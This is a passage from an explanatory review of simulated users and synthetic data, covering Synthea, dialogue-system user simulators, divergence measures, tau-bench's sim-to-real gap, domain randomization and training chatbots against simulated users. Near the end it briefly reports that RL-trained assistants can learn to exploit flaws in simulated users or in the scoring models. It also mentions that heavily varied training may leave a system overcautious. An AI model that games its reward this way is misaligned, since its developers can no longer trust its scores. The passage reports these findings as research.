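A more ambitious fix is to extract the rules from real records, as Han did with Korean. *Automatic Extraction of Rules for Generating Synthetic Patient Data* does this for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain cancer, using registry reports on 1,441 German patients. A program counted how often each event followed another and how long after, then turned the counts into a module with 418 steps. The researchers then generated about 100,000 synthetic patients.

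Tumour locations mostly matched the real ones, differing by at most two to three percentage points, and survival times were similar. Ages at diagnosis were 2.5% to 12.5% too low. The module draws them from a symmetrical bell curve, while most real patients are in a fairly narrow age range and a few are much younger. The program also kept only the first treatment of each type to make the calculation manageable, so no synthetic patient has a second operation.

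To protect privacy, the researchers left out the rarest tumour locations, which removed more of the variation. A rule based on a handful of people might reveal something about them. The comparison used the same records that supplied the rules, so it shows how much of the variation among those patients the module kept, not how well it would describe others.

Modules that are accurate individually can still produce unrealistic combinations of illnesses. *SynthAgent* (2026) criticises rule-based patient generators as largely deterministic and says that they miss subtle patterns in which illnesses occur together. The first criticism is a little unfair to Synthea, which chooses at random at many of its branches, but the second is more convincing. Modules affect each other only through information their writers chose to share, so if nobody has linked two diseases, patients get them independently,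 like the features in the toy dialect generator.

Many users don't need any of these repairs. Cruz and Rey-Blanco (2026), in *PySynthea*, rewrote Synthea in Python and kept the original modules unchanged. They say its users value freedom from privacy regulations more than exact statistics. A developer checking that hospital software can store a blood-pressure reading needs the reading to be in the right format, but it doesn't matter if the pressure never falls. But a program trained on the 2019 records to predict who will respond to blood-pressure medication would have learned that nobody does.

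## Replacing the rules with a language model

Synthea's patients kept their high blood pressure because nobody had written a rule for recovery. Language models learn from text by huge numbers of people, so they can produce behaviour that their developers never listed. This should largely solve the problem of missing forms, but a model could still produce them at the wrong rates or in the wrong combinations. Researchers have studied this most closely in simulated users, programs that play the customer while developers train or test a chatbot.

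### Customers with an agenda

Early simulated users ran on tables of probabilities. *In-Context Learning User Simulators for Task-Oriented Dialog Systems* (Terragni, Filipavicius and colleagues, 2023) describes a 1997 model that chose each user action based only on what the system had just done. The simulated user could ask for an Italian restaurant and then, two turns later, for a Chinese one, because it had no goal to stick to.

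Agenda-based simulators, which date from 2007, added goals and rules for pursuing them. The program might start with the goal of booking an Italian restaurant for two on Monday. It turns the goal into a stack of things to say, called the agenda, takes items off the top as the conversation goes on, and uses templates to put them into words ("I am looking for an Italian restaurant"). *Metaphorical User Simulators for Evaluating Task-oriented Dialogue Systems*, a 2022 paper, reports that these automatic agendas did not always follow the order in which real customers raised things. Simulators that learned from recorded conversations did better, in one case after only 100 annotated examples.

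Terragni and colleagues tried a quicker method. They gave a general-purpose language model a goal and two sample conversations, and let it talk to a booking system. They compared it with an agenda-based user over 200 conversations each:

| User | Conversations that met every goal | Different words | Different three-word sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda with templates | 83% | 527 | 3,867 |
| GPT-3.5 | 30% | 871 | 6,985 |
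| Real people | not measured | 919 | 7,678 |

The language model came much closer to the range of words people use, but it played the customer less reliably. It sometimes failed to ask about the price range or ended the conversation early, and some of the prompted models began responding as the assistant.

But the booking system caused some of the failures. It couldn't interpret questions such as "How much is it?", and when it understood nothing it said goodbye. The agenda-based user did well partly because its sentences closely matched what the system could interpret, much as Han's synthetic Korean did well on a word list that shared its forms. A developer who tested only with the agenda-based user would have seen a high score and missed that the system ended conversations with people who asked the price.

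Learning from data doesn't guarantee variety. When Terragni and colleagues replaced the agenda's templates with a program that had learned to write sentences, the vocabulary shrank from 527 words to 327. *MirrorBench* (2026) also found that a simulator can convince a judge that it is human and still match human vocabulary poorly.

### Grammar and social class

Vocabulary counts are weak evidence of whether a model varies its language as people do. Duncan (2024), in *Does ChatGPT have sociolinguistic competence?*, had ChatGPT generate interviews like the ones sociolinguists conduct, and examined seven grammatical features. ChatGPT produced almost no variation in features where schoolbooks would call one of the forms incorrect. Its training text surely contained those "incorrect" forms, so the likely problem was a firing rate close to zero rather than a gap in the feature inventory.

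ChatGPT did better on the choice between two socially accepted forms, "I think that she left" and "I think she left". It dropped "that" about as often as people do, and the rate depended on the surrounding words, as it does in human speech. Multi-VALUE's fixed rates cannot vary in this way. But ChatGPT did not reproduce how social factors affect the choice. Duncan suspects that the training text and the later training on human feedback are responsible. The chatbot he tested is now old, so his results are best read as an early example of the problem.

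Bassignana, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Adapt to Language Variation across Socioeconomic Status?*, tested newer models, including GPT-5. They collected Reddit posts and YouTube captions from communities of lower and higher socioeconomic status, gave four models the first 25 words of each text, and asked them to complete it. They compared the completions with what people had written, using 94 measures such as word length, pronouns and sentence structure.

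The models adjusted their style only slightly. They reproduced the direction of some differences, such as the greater use of pronouns and adverbs in the lower-status communities. Their word lengths barely differed between the groups until the prompt stated the writer's status. All four models then exaggerated the difference, giving lower-status writers shorter words than those writers really use and higher-status writers longer ones. A dialect generator exaggerates in a similar way when it applies a common feature at every opportunity.

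Some differences between the groups were reversed in the models' output. Lower-status writers on Reddit wrote longer texts, but Mistral and Qwen wrote longer completions for the higher-status group.

The real differences were often small too. By one standard formula, the lower-status Reddit posts needed a school reading level of 7.04 and the higher-status posts 7.18, so a model that hardly adjusted would not be far wrong on that measure. Bassignana and colleagues inferred status from topics, looking for posts about poverty and frugality for the lower-status group and about hobbies such as golf and sailing for the higher-status group. Plenty of frugal people are well off, which probably blurs the contrast between the groups but doesn't explain why the models exaggerated when the group was named.

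### How to measure a missing behaviour

Comparing features one at a time becomes unwieldy when users can differ in hundreds of ways. An alternative is to sort conversations into types of behaviour and compare how common each type is among real and simulated users. Suppose a shop's chatbot makes a mistake, and customers react in four ways:

| Reaction | Share of real users | Share of simulated users |
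|---|---|---|
| Repeats the request politely | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Asks a question | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Complains | 0.2 | 0 |
| Leaves | 0.1 | 0 |

A common measure of the gap is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. Let $P(c)$ be the share of real users who show behaviour $c$ and $Q(c)$ the share of simulated users who do. The forward and backward versions are:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \parallel Q) = \sum_c P(c)\ln\frac{P(c)}{Q(c)} \qquad \mathrm{KL}(Q \parallel P) = \sum_c Q(c)\ln\frac{Q(c)}{P(c)}$$

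Both are zero when the shares are identical. Backward KL averages over what simulated users do, so it rises when they do things that real users rarely do. Here it is 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.4) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.3), or about 0.39. The two missing reactions add nothing because their simulated share is zero.

Forward KL averages over what real users do, so it rises when the simulator leaves out something they do. The term for complaints is 0.2 × ln(0.2/0), which is infinite, so the total is infinite too. Backward KL is moderate, even though 30% of the real customers have no counterpart in the simulation, because no simulated user did anything a real user wouldn't.

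Researchers avoid infinite values by smoothing, which means adding a small amount to every count. With 100 real and 100 simulated users, adding one imaginary user to each reaction gives a forward KL of 0.65, while adding a quarter of a user gives 1.04. Because the value depends heavily on this arbitrary choice, it is only useful for comparing simulators under the same settings.

The Jensen-Shannon divergence doesn't have this problem. It compares each set of shares with the average of the two, here 0.55, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.05, and then takes the mean of the two results:

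$$\mathrm{JS}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(P \parallel M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(Q \parallel M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q)$$

With natural logarithms, it runs from 0 for identical shares to 0.69 for groups with no behaviour in common. For the shop's customers it is 0.12.

### Twenty-four simulators and one missing tone of voice

Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, applied these measures to 24 simulators. They took 10,000 real conversations in which people asked a chatbot for help, half with coding and half with writing. A language model inferred each person's goals, and each simulator then pursued the same goals in conversation with another chatbot.

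Next, a language model described how the user behaved in each conversation, including how they made requests, gave background and responded to answers. A program sorted the descriptions into 500 groups by similarity. To check the groups, the researchers showed 15 people sets of three descriptions, two from one group and one from another. The participants picked out the odd one 86.7% of the time.

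These are some of the Jensen-Shannon divergences from real users:

| Compared with real users | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Other real users with similar goals | 0.028 | 0.020 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.246 | 0.466 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.248 | 0.479 |
| HumanLM-opinion, trained to simulate users | 0.247 | 0.531 |
| UserLM-8b, trained on real users' messages | 0.349 | 0.411 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.608 | 0.660 |

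The two sets of real users were about as similar as they could be. With 5,000 conversations in each set and 500 groups, chance alone would produce a divergence of roughly 0.025. The best simulators were about nine times as far from real users on coding, and further still on writing. (UserLM-8b's lead on writing may be partly due to its training data, which overlaps with the test.)

The simulators looked much closer to real users when Mehri and colleagues skipped the descriptions and sorted the raw conversations. They attribute this to shared topics and wording, which is plausible because every simulated conversation took its goal from a real one. A developer who only checks that simulated messages look like real ones could easily miss the difference in behaviour.

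When Gemini 3.1 Pro simulated users in coding conversations, it asked for alternatives, rejected solutions and pointed out errors about as often as people did, but its tone differed. It rarely reproduced users who write curt messages and give orders. Instead, its users often said thank you, hello and goodbye.

Bigger models weren't reliably better simulators. Llama's 8-billion-parameter model simulated real users more closely than its 70-billion-parameter one. In a preliminary test on writing, a small Qwen model was also closer before it was trained as an assistant than after, which fits Duncan's suspicion about that stage of training.

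Mixing simulators can bring back some of the variation. For each conversation, Mehri and colleagues picked one of two models at random to play the user. If one model never complains and the other never asks questions, the mixture can still contain both complaints and questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 together had a divergence of 0.226 on coding, lower than either alone. Of the 11 pairs they tried, six had a lower divergence than either model alone on coding, and seven did on writing. Mixing Gemma with Claude Haiku 4.5 raised the divergence from 0.297 for Gemma alone to 0.346.

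The improvements are modest because many models have the same faults. In 30% of the comparisons between simulators, the divergence was below 0.10, so those simulators were far more like each other than like people. Agreement between two simulators is therefore weak evidence that either is right.

### The easy customer

A wrong mix of users matters more when it changes a test's result. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, measured this effect with τ-bench, a popular test for customer-service agents that can look up and change orders or flight bookings. A language model normally plays the customer. Zhou and colleagues instead had 451 people play the customer in 165 tasks, with three conversations per task. They then compared these people with 31 simulators facing the same agent.

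An index from 0 to 100 summarizes the results by averaging six scores: communication style, how users give information, how they clarify things, how they react to errors, how often the agent succeeds and how users rate the agent. Separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other, while the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0.

Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29% of people's, and 49% were polite, compared with 15.3% of people's. Simulators also tended to give more details at once. A real customer might ask for help with a return and give a first name, while a simulated one gives a full name, an email address, an order number and a date. When things went wrong, people were more likely to blame the agent, while simulators more often tried another approach without complaint.

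Zhou and colleagues describe this as an "easy mode" for the agent. It succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with real people and in up to 77.8% with simulators. The agent succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose models than with people. It succeeded less often with the simulators trained specially to imitate users, but Zhou and colleagues attribute this to those simulators' difficulty in following complicated instructions.

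A simulator could score 100 for behaviour without capturing the variation between people, because the index compares averages. For each feature, it divides twice the smaller rate by the sum of the two rates, so GPT-4o's score for politeness is 2 × 15.3/(49.0 + 15.3), or 48%. As with a dialect generator's firing rate, the average could be right even if every simulated customer were equally polite.

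Simulators can also rank differently on the index and the divergence measure. HumanLM-opinion nearly tied for first place on Mehri and colleagues' coding conversations but scored only 46.9 on Zhou and colleagues' index. Mehri and colleagues gave simulators a broad goal, while Zhou and colleagues gave them a detailed role in a flight or shopping task. A simulator that is realistic in one setting may be unrealistic in another, so developers have to check it in the setting where they plan to use it.

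### Ratings and the success check

Simulated users can also rate the service after a conversation, and here too they were generous. Zhou and colleagues looked most closely at GPT-5.1, which was typical in this respect. It overrated how human the agent seemed by 55% of the scale and was much more willing to use the agent again. On whether the agent had completed the task, it was slightly stricter than people were. (Language models that judge pairs of answers for alignment training have a similar role.)

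τ-bench itself doesn't ask for opinions. A fixed rule compares the final state of the shop's or airline's database with the expected one and gives a 1 or a 0. People judged the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the rule failed and in about 67% of those it passed. Knowing the rule's verdict would therefore tell a developer almost nothing about whether the customer thought the task had succeeded. Ratings of efficiency and other qualities also hardly differed between the two groups.

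This doesn't prove the rule is wrong. A customer may leave happy because the agent promised a refund that it never recorded, and the database check would catch this. But a rule with one expected outcome can fail an agent that found another acceptable solution, and it cannot distinguish a finished task from a correct refusal. Other researchers have also found errors in this version of τ-bench. The rule and the customer seem to measure different things, and neither should be used in place of the other.

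### Users in four countries

An average over all users can also hide large differences between groups. For *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to play the customer in 18 of τ-bench's retail tasks, with GPT-4o always as the agent. Most groups had about 40 people, and each person did four tasks.

The researchers divided the tasks into six levels by how often the agent had succeeded with a simulated user. At each level, they took the difference between its success with real and simulated users, ignoring the sign. The average of these differences, weighted by the number of human attempts, is the calibration error. These are the results for people aged 18 to 34:

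| Users | Calibration error (points) | Agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 13.0 | 49.2% |
| Kenya | 15.6 | 43.5% |
| Nigeria | 17.6 | 43.7% |
| India | 18.9 | 46.2% |
| US, African American English | 18.9 | 41.0% |

The simulation was most accurate for young speakers of Standard American English. Across all ages, the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of the time with speakers of African American English, a difference too large to be due to chance. Among people over 55, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, though only 22 speakers of African American English were in that age group. The differences in success between countries were small enough to be due to chance.

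Part of the calibration error comes from how the researchers sorted the tasks. They put a task in the hardest level if the agent failed all five attempts with the simulated user. An agent with a true success rate of 20% would fail all five about a third of the time, and would then look better than expected with real people, who succeeded in 30.8% of those tasks. In the easiest level, luck has the opposite effect. The sorting inflates the error for everybody, but it can't explain why the error was 20.3 points for speakers of African American English and 11.7 for speakers of Standard American English, because both groups were compared with the same simulated results.

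The study also doesn't show that dialect grammar caused the failures. Participants reported their own race and dialect, and someone who speaks African American English may write to a shop in standard English. The gap remained after the researchers allowed for age, education, experience with AI and the difficulty of the task, but it could still come from how people explained what they wanted or how they read the instructions. Rewriting the simulated user's messages with Multi-VALUE's rules therefore might not reproduce the gap.

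Conversations with simulated users also fail for different reasons. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with real people. The agent alone was at fault in 48.9% of the simulated failures and 24.5% of the human ones. The user alone was at fault in 40.0% of the simulated failures and 62.2% of the human ones. Real people misunderstand things, leave out details or follow only part of the instructions. A developer working from simulated failures would spend time correcting the agent's actions, when the agent more often needed to handle a confused customer.

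The choice of simulator also affected the success rate. On the full set of 115 retail tasks, the same agent succeeded 67.0% of the time when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did. A gain of about nine points from a new version of the agent would normally count as a clear improvement.

### Prompts, examples and training

Developers can try to fix a simulator by describing human behaviour in its prompt. Seshadri and colleagues found that asking for less politeness reduced the calibration error for some of the worst-served groups. Zhou and colleagues wrote a fuller prompt based on their own findings and tested it with GPT-5-mini on 50 tasks. Some features moved closer to human behaviour, but the overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. Such a prompt is again a set of handwritten rules, and correcting one behaviour can make others less realistic.

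Examples of real conversations seem to work better. *ConvApparel* (Meshi, Balog and colleagues, 2026) draws on 4,146 conversations in which 897 people shopped for clothes with a chatbot. The researchers secretly sent about a fifth of the tasks to a deliberately bad chatbot that misread keywords and dwelt on irrelevant trivia. People reported less satisfaction and more frustration with it, so the data contains some of the ways people's behavior changes with the situation.

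Meshi and colleagues built three simulators from Google's Gemini models. They gave the first only written instructions, gave the second those instructions plus three similar real conversations at each turn, and trained the third on the human conversations. The two simulators that used human data were closer to people on most measures, such as message length and how often they accepted a recommendation.

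The more interesting test used only conversations with the good chatbot as examples or training data, then had the simulators talk to the bad one. The instructed simulator remained "unnaturally polite and patient", according to a later summary also called *ConvApparel* (Meshi and Goldman, 2026). The other two expressed more frustration, asked more questions and rejected more suggestions, roughly as people did. They had learned something about how customers respond to bad service from customers who had mostly received good service.

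The evidence for frustration is indirect, because a language model judged it from the text. Its judgments of real users' frustration correlated only weakly with the users' own reports (about 0.17). Human observers did no better, so the difficulty may be that people don't type everything they feel.

None of the three simulators passed for human. A program trained to spot simulated conversations was right 99% of the time, and one that only counted words and word pairs was right 92% of the time. Two separate groups of real users were statistically indistinguishable in their behaviour. The trained simulator's conversations lacked the most obvious signs of simulation, and a detector trained on the instructed simulator's conversations classified 96% of them as human. But a detector trained on the trained simulator's conversations identified them correctly every time.

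### Rules and models side by side

These studies show that language models fall short of people. They provide much less evidence on whether models are better than rules, because neither the three comparisons of simulated and real users from τ-bench and the clothes shop nor Mehri and colleagues' comparison of 24 simulators included an agenda-based simulated user. The direct evidence is mostly older and consists of Terragni and colleagues' comparison, which used a model from 2023, and the 2022 comparison with simulators that had learned from recorded conversations.

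Still, language models have a few clear advantages over rules for finding out where a system breaks. GPT-3.5 used far more words than the agenda's templates, and its unexpected phrasing exposed faults that the templates had missed. ChatGPT varied its use of "that" with the surrounding words, which a rule that fires at a fixed rate cannot do. The simulators given human examples reacted to bad service without anyone writing a rule for it.

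Rules give programmers more control than a language model does. If a company's records show that 20% of its customers complain after a mistake, a programmer can make exactly 20% of simulated customers complain, and can make those same customers impatient in other ways. Zhou and colleagues' failed prompt suggests that it is harder to get a model to do this through instructions. Meshi and colleagues acknowledge that their focus on realism gave them less control.

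The two methods can also work together, with rules setting each customer's traits and a model writing the messages. DialectLLM divides the work this way, though it draws each dialect feature separately. A simulated shop could jointly draw each customer's patience, typical message length and tendency to leave out details from real customers' records. The model would supply the vocabulary that templates lack, but the range of customers would still depend on which traits the programmer had thought to record.

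## Carrying what is learned in simulation over to real people

A simulated customer can be useful for training without matching a real one in every respect. Random letter errors helped a language model understand South Tyrolean, even though they look nothing like it. Theorists and roboticists have studied when such imperfect practice carries over, and other researchers have tested it with people, first in a cooking game and later with chatbots.

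### A limit on the error

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on how badly a model trained in one setting can do in another. It applies to yes-or-no labels, such as whether a customer is complaining. For a model $h$ trained on simulated data, it is:

$$\varepsilon_{\text{real}}(h) \le \varepsilon_{\text{sim}}(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d(\text{sim},\text{real}) + \lambda$$

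Here $\varepsilon$ is the share of wrong answers, $d$ is a distance between the two kinds of data, and $\lambda$ is the sum of the errors on simulated and real data for the best single model for both. If $h$ is wrong on 4% of simulated messages, half the distance is 10 percentage points, and the best single model is wrong on 2% of simulated and 5% of real messages, then $h$ is wrong on at most 21% of real messages.

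The distance depends on the type of model. Any two models of that type will disagree at some rate on simulated data and at some rate on real data. The distance is twice the largest gap between those two rates for any pair.

On real data, $h$ can be wrong only where the best joint model is wrong or where the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement on real data exceeds their rate on simulated data by at most half the distance. On simulated data, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Combining these bounds gives the formula.

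Error on rule-generated data is the easiest part to reduce, because the program can always generate more examples. The distance between the simulated and real data grows when the rules leave out forms, use them at the wrong rates or combine them wrongly, but only if the type of model being used responds to the difference. For models that ignore the order of letters, like the one Belinkov and Bisk built, scrambled and normal words are identical, so the distance between them is zero.

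The joint error $\lambda$ is large when the correct answer for the same input differs between simulated and real data. In Synthea's 2019 records, nobody's blood pressure fell after treatment, so a model that was right about those patients would be wrong about most real ones. More records from the same program would not help, and measuring $\lambda$ requires labeled real data.

The distance is easier to check, because it needs no labels. Ben-David and colleagues estimate a simpler version by training a classifier to tell the two kinds of data apart. If the classifier is right with probability $a$ on an even mixture, half the distance is $2a-1$, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect classification. For a classifier that is right 99% of the time, like the one that spotted simulated clothes shoppers, this value would be 0.98, and the formula would then allow almost any error. That is a worst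 case, because the classifier may rely on a difference that doesn't matter for the task, such as a lack of typing errors.

The formula also assumes that a model's answers don't affect its later inputs. He and Xu (2026), in *What Transfers in Robot Learning?*, therefore treat it only as an analogy for robots, whose mistakes change their surroundings and lead to further mistakes. The same problem arises in conversations, where a confusing reply changes what the user types next.

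### Correcting the frequencies

If the rules produce everything that people do but at the wrong rates, a developer can count some examples more heavily than others. Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019), in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*, give the standard weight for an example $x$:

$$w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{real}}(x)}{p_{\text{sim}}(x)}$$

Weights can correct the toy dialect generator's mix of dropped "is" and doubled negations without any new sentences:

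| Features in the sentence | Real speakers | Toy generator | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 45% | 36% | 1.25 |
| Only one | 30% | 48% | 0.63 |
| Neither | 25% | 16% | 1.56 |

The weighted error on generated sentences then estimates the error on real ones, as long as the generated and real sentences within each row are otherwise alike and a given sentence has the same right answer in both settings.

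Weights work less well for whole speakers. In the example where each speaker has 20 chances to use a form, about a third of the real speakers use it 18 times or more. A generator with a fixed rate of 50% produces such a speaker about once in 5,000 tries. Each one would need a weight of roughly 1,700, and a sample of a thousand generated speakers would probably contain none.

The formula divides by zero for any form that the rules never produce, such as "ain't" in the toy generator. Johansson and colleagues therefore require the simulator to produce everything that occurs in reality with at least some minimum probability. Otherwise, reweighting cannot be used as it stands. Han's more realistic frequencies had the same limit, because they could not supply the missing Korean forms.

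The developer must also estimate the weights, which requires samples of both real and simulated inputs. In *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation*, Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026) cap very large weights. This stops a few unusual examples from dominating the training, but it also undercounts rare behaviour. According to *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020), the real sample is necessary however much labelled simulated data there is.

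Even a sample of real data may not be enough if the simulator leaves out some combinations of characteristics. Johansson and colleagues give an abstract example that can be illustrated with customer messages. In the simulator, every complaint is short and every compliment is long. Among real customers, every complaint is long and every compliment is short. Half the messages are short in both cases. A model that learns to recognise complaints by their length is right about every simulated message and wrong about every real one, while a model that learns from the words is right about both. Unlabelled real messages don't show which model is better.

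Johansson and colleagues also compare two simulators. The first covers every real case, but at very different rates from those in real data. The second misses some real cases but has a more similar overall distribution. A common distance measure rates the second as closer to the real data, although only the first allows reliable learning. Training data with too much variety is therefore usually safer than data with slightly too little.

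### Varying everything

Domain randomization takes this to an extreme. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, wanted a program that could find an object on a table from a webcam picture. They used a fast, unrealistic renderer and changed the scene for every training image:

| Part of the scene | What varied |
|---|---|
| Objects | Positions, and up to ten other objects as distractions |
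| Surfaces | Random colours, gradients or checks on the objects, table, floor, background and robot |
| Camera | Position within a box of 10 × 5 × 10 cm, angle and field of view |
| Lights | Number, position, direction and shine |
| Image | Amount and type of random noise |

The simulator set each object's position, so the images could be labelled automatically. Because colours were random, the program could not use them to find an object and had to rely on shape and size. The randomness was meant to make the program treat a real photograph as one more variation.

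On 480 real photographs, the program was off by about 1.5 cm on average, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 cm in simulation. A robot using it picked up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts. Accuracy fell sharply when training used fewer than 1,000 different sets of textures.

The choice of what to vary mattered even more. When Tobin and colleagues left the distracting objects out of training, the error on real tables with distractions rose from 1.8 to 7.2 cm, while removing the random noise made almost no difference. The distractions didn't have to be realistic. A similar program trained among plain geometric shapes found a can of Spam among other groceries, and the robot picked it up in nine of ten attempts.

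*Domain Randomization and Generative Models for Robotic Grasping* (2017) traces domain randomization to Jakobi, who proposed in 1997 to completely randomize the aspects of a simulator that have no basis in reality and slightly randomize those that do.

Randomization is harder to apply to people. Lighting, colour and camera angle are obvious things to vary, but someone has to discover how people differ before a programmer can vary those traits. Randomizing Synthea's existing settings would never have produced a patient whose blood pressure fell. Robots have similar trouble with cloth, because camera images don't show its stretch and stiffness. A robot that He and Xu describe, trained with randomized images and physics, succeeded about 90% of the time on the easiest cloth task but only 40% of the time at folding diagonally. They think that increasing the randomization does the least to narrow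 this gap, though the experiments they compare are too different to rank.

A second difficulty is that surface details carry meaning in human behaviour. Repainting a simulated cube doesn't change its position, so the position label stays correct, but making a message curt may turn a neutral request into a sign of frustration, which calls for a different reply. Too much variation is also a problem, because a system that is ready for every imaginable user may be overcautious with ordinary ones.

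### Cooking with strangers

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) ran an early test with human partners in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. Programs that practised against copies of themselves had already beaten experts at competitive games such as Go, where an opponent's mistake only helps the program. In one of the paper's small examples, a program playing against a person scores 3 points if the person plays as predicted and 7 if the person makes a mistake. In the cooperative version, the two would share a score of 8, but a similar mistake reduces it to 1.

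The researchers built a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup and serve it. Some agents practised with copies of themselves, some with a population of other agents, and the rest with an imitator, a program that had learned to copy human moves from recorded games. The researchers had about 16 recorded games for each of five kitchens. They used half to train this imitator and half to train a second one, which played the human partner in simulated tests.

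The agents that had never practised with an imitator played very well with each other but much worse with the second imitator. Those that had practised with the first imitator played far better with the second.

Then 60 people each played all five kitchens with one type of agent. The agent that had practised with an imitator scored higher than both others in three kitchens and about the same as the better of them in the remaining two. Its overall advantage was too large to be chance, but smaller than in simulation. Carroll and colleagues suggest that people learned their partner's habits and worked around them, which the imitators never did. In a ring-shaped kitchen, for example, agents that had practised with copies of themselves tended to keep going in one direction and collided with people until the people gave way. The simulated test also had an advantage like that of Han's word list,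 because its training and test partners were made by the same method.

The imitator may have helped only because it was less predictable than a trained agent. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely but could not rule it out. They also proposed domain randomization for partners, using a pool of human models that together cover what people do, even if the individual models are inaccurate.

Later work shows that results depend heavily on which partners are in the training pool. In *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023), an agent trained with a varied pool of artificial partners was paired with a person who preferred to cook with tomatoes. It ignored the tomatoes, added onions and produced worthless soup. But in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), an agent trained on deliberately different conventions was the only one in the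 study to do better with people in the ring-shaped kitchen than an expert human partner did, though the difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.045).

These results are compatible. A program that searches for different ways to score can discover that there are two ways round a ring. A fondness for tomatoes earns no extra points, so the pool will include it only if someone knows that people have such preferences.

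### Chatbots trained on simulated users

Developers now train chatbots in much the same way. In reinforcement learning, the chatbot tries many replies and training strengthens the ones that score well, including those that score well only because of a flaw in the simulated user. *User simulators bridge RL with real-world interaction* (Lin and Tomlin, 2025) gives the example of a simulated student who understands every explanation at once. A tutor trained with this student doesn't score higher for explaining things better. A simulated doctor doesn't score higher for asking questions if the simulated patient volunteers every symptom.

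Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, measured the effect on real users. They trained copies of one small assistant, Qwen2.5-3B, and changed only the simulated user. All the simulated users in the main comparison were versions of the same larger model, with 14 billion parameters:

- a role-playing model, which followed written instructions to act like a person and wrote its own opening message;
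- the same model with a real person's opening message;
- the same again, with a persona drawn at random for each conversation;
- a model fitted to the users' side of about 270,000 real conversations with ChatGPT models, following the method that *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) had used for UserLM-8b. It too began with a real opening message.

Each simulated user had a goal that the assistant could not see. After up to five exchanges, two language models scored the conversation from 0 to 10, and training adjusted the assistant towards higher scores. One training run used about 100,000 simulated conversations.

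In the test with people, 283 participants worked on a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement. They took at least five turns, and at each one they saw replies from two unnamed assistants, chose one and continued from it. Ties count as half a win.

| Comparison | Win rate of the first assistant | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with role-playing model vs untrained | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |
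| Trained with fitted model vs untrained | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
| Trained with fitted model vs trained with role-playing model | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |

Participants therefore detected no improvement from training with the role-playing model. Training with the fitted model produced a modest improvement. Participants often described the assistant trained with the fitted model as more personal and attentive to context, though some found its responses too long or too literary.

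The intervals account for chance differences among participants' choices but not between training runs, and Suh and colleagues trained each version of this assistant only once. They did repeat the training with a smaller assistant, and the simulated users ranked in the same order on an automatic test.

### Personas and size

The automatic test, WildBench, uses 1,024 real conversations. The assistant writes the next reply, and other language models check it against a list of requirements for that conversation.

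| Simulated user in training | Requirements met | Win rate over untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.1% | – |
| Role-playing model | 53.6% | 55.4% |
| With real opening message | 56.6% | 59.9% |
| With real opening message and personas | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| Fitted model | 61.5% | 68.4% |

Real opening messages account for 3.0 points of the 7.9-point gap between the plain role-playing model and the fitted one. The human study compared only those two models, so some of the fitted model's advantage there may come from its real opening messages rather than from how it behaved afterwards.

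The personas were a small attempt at domain randomization for people. They included users who were impatient, made frequent typing errors, or wandered off the subject and asked for things the assistant could not do. The list of traits was short, and someone had to think of each one. In a direct comparison, the assistant trained with the personas won 51.0% of the time against the one trained without them, a difference that could be due to chance.

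Suh and colleagues replaced the role-playing model with newer, larger ones of 14 and 32 billion parameters, and neither produced a significantly better assistant. Larger fitted models did help, but only at 32 billion parameters. The assistant trained with a fitted model of that size won 56.8% of comparisons with the one trained with a 14-billion-parameter model, which was no better than the one trained with a 7-billion-parameter model. Suh and colleagues suspect that a stronger role-playing model writes more fluently without becoming more like a person, while a larger fitted model learns more about how people write.

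### Meeting an unfamiliar user

Suh and colleagues also tested each assistant with simulated users it had not trained with. One was a second fitted model, based on conversations from a separate collection with mostly newer chatbots. The scores run from 0 to 100:

| Simulated user in the test | Untrained | Trained with role-playing model | Trained with personas | Trained with fitted model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
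| Role-playing model | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Fitted model | 60.9 | 72.9 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Second fitted model | 61.1 | 73.0 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

A developer who tested only with the role-playing model would see almost no difference between the trained assistants. Tests with the fitted models showed a clear difference, which grew as the conversation went on because the assistant trained with role-playing and real openings performed worse on later messages.

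Suh and colleagues propose such tests as a practical substitute for testing with people. The tests rank the assistants correctly but exaggerate the gains. When tested with the second fitted user, the assistant trained with the plain role-playing model scored 12 points above the untrained one, but real people had no preference between them. The tasks were different, and the scores came from the same two language models that had rewarded the assistants in training, so the assistants may have learned to do what those models score highly.

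### Where the simulated user mattered less

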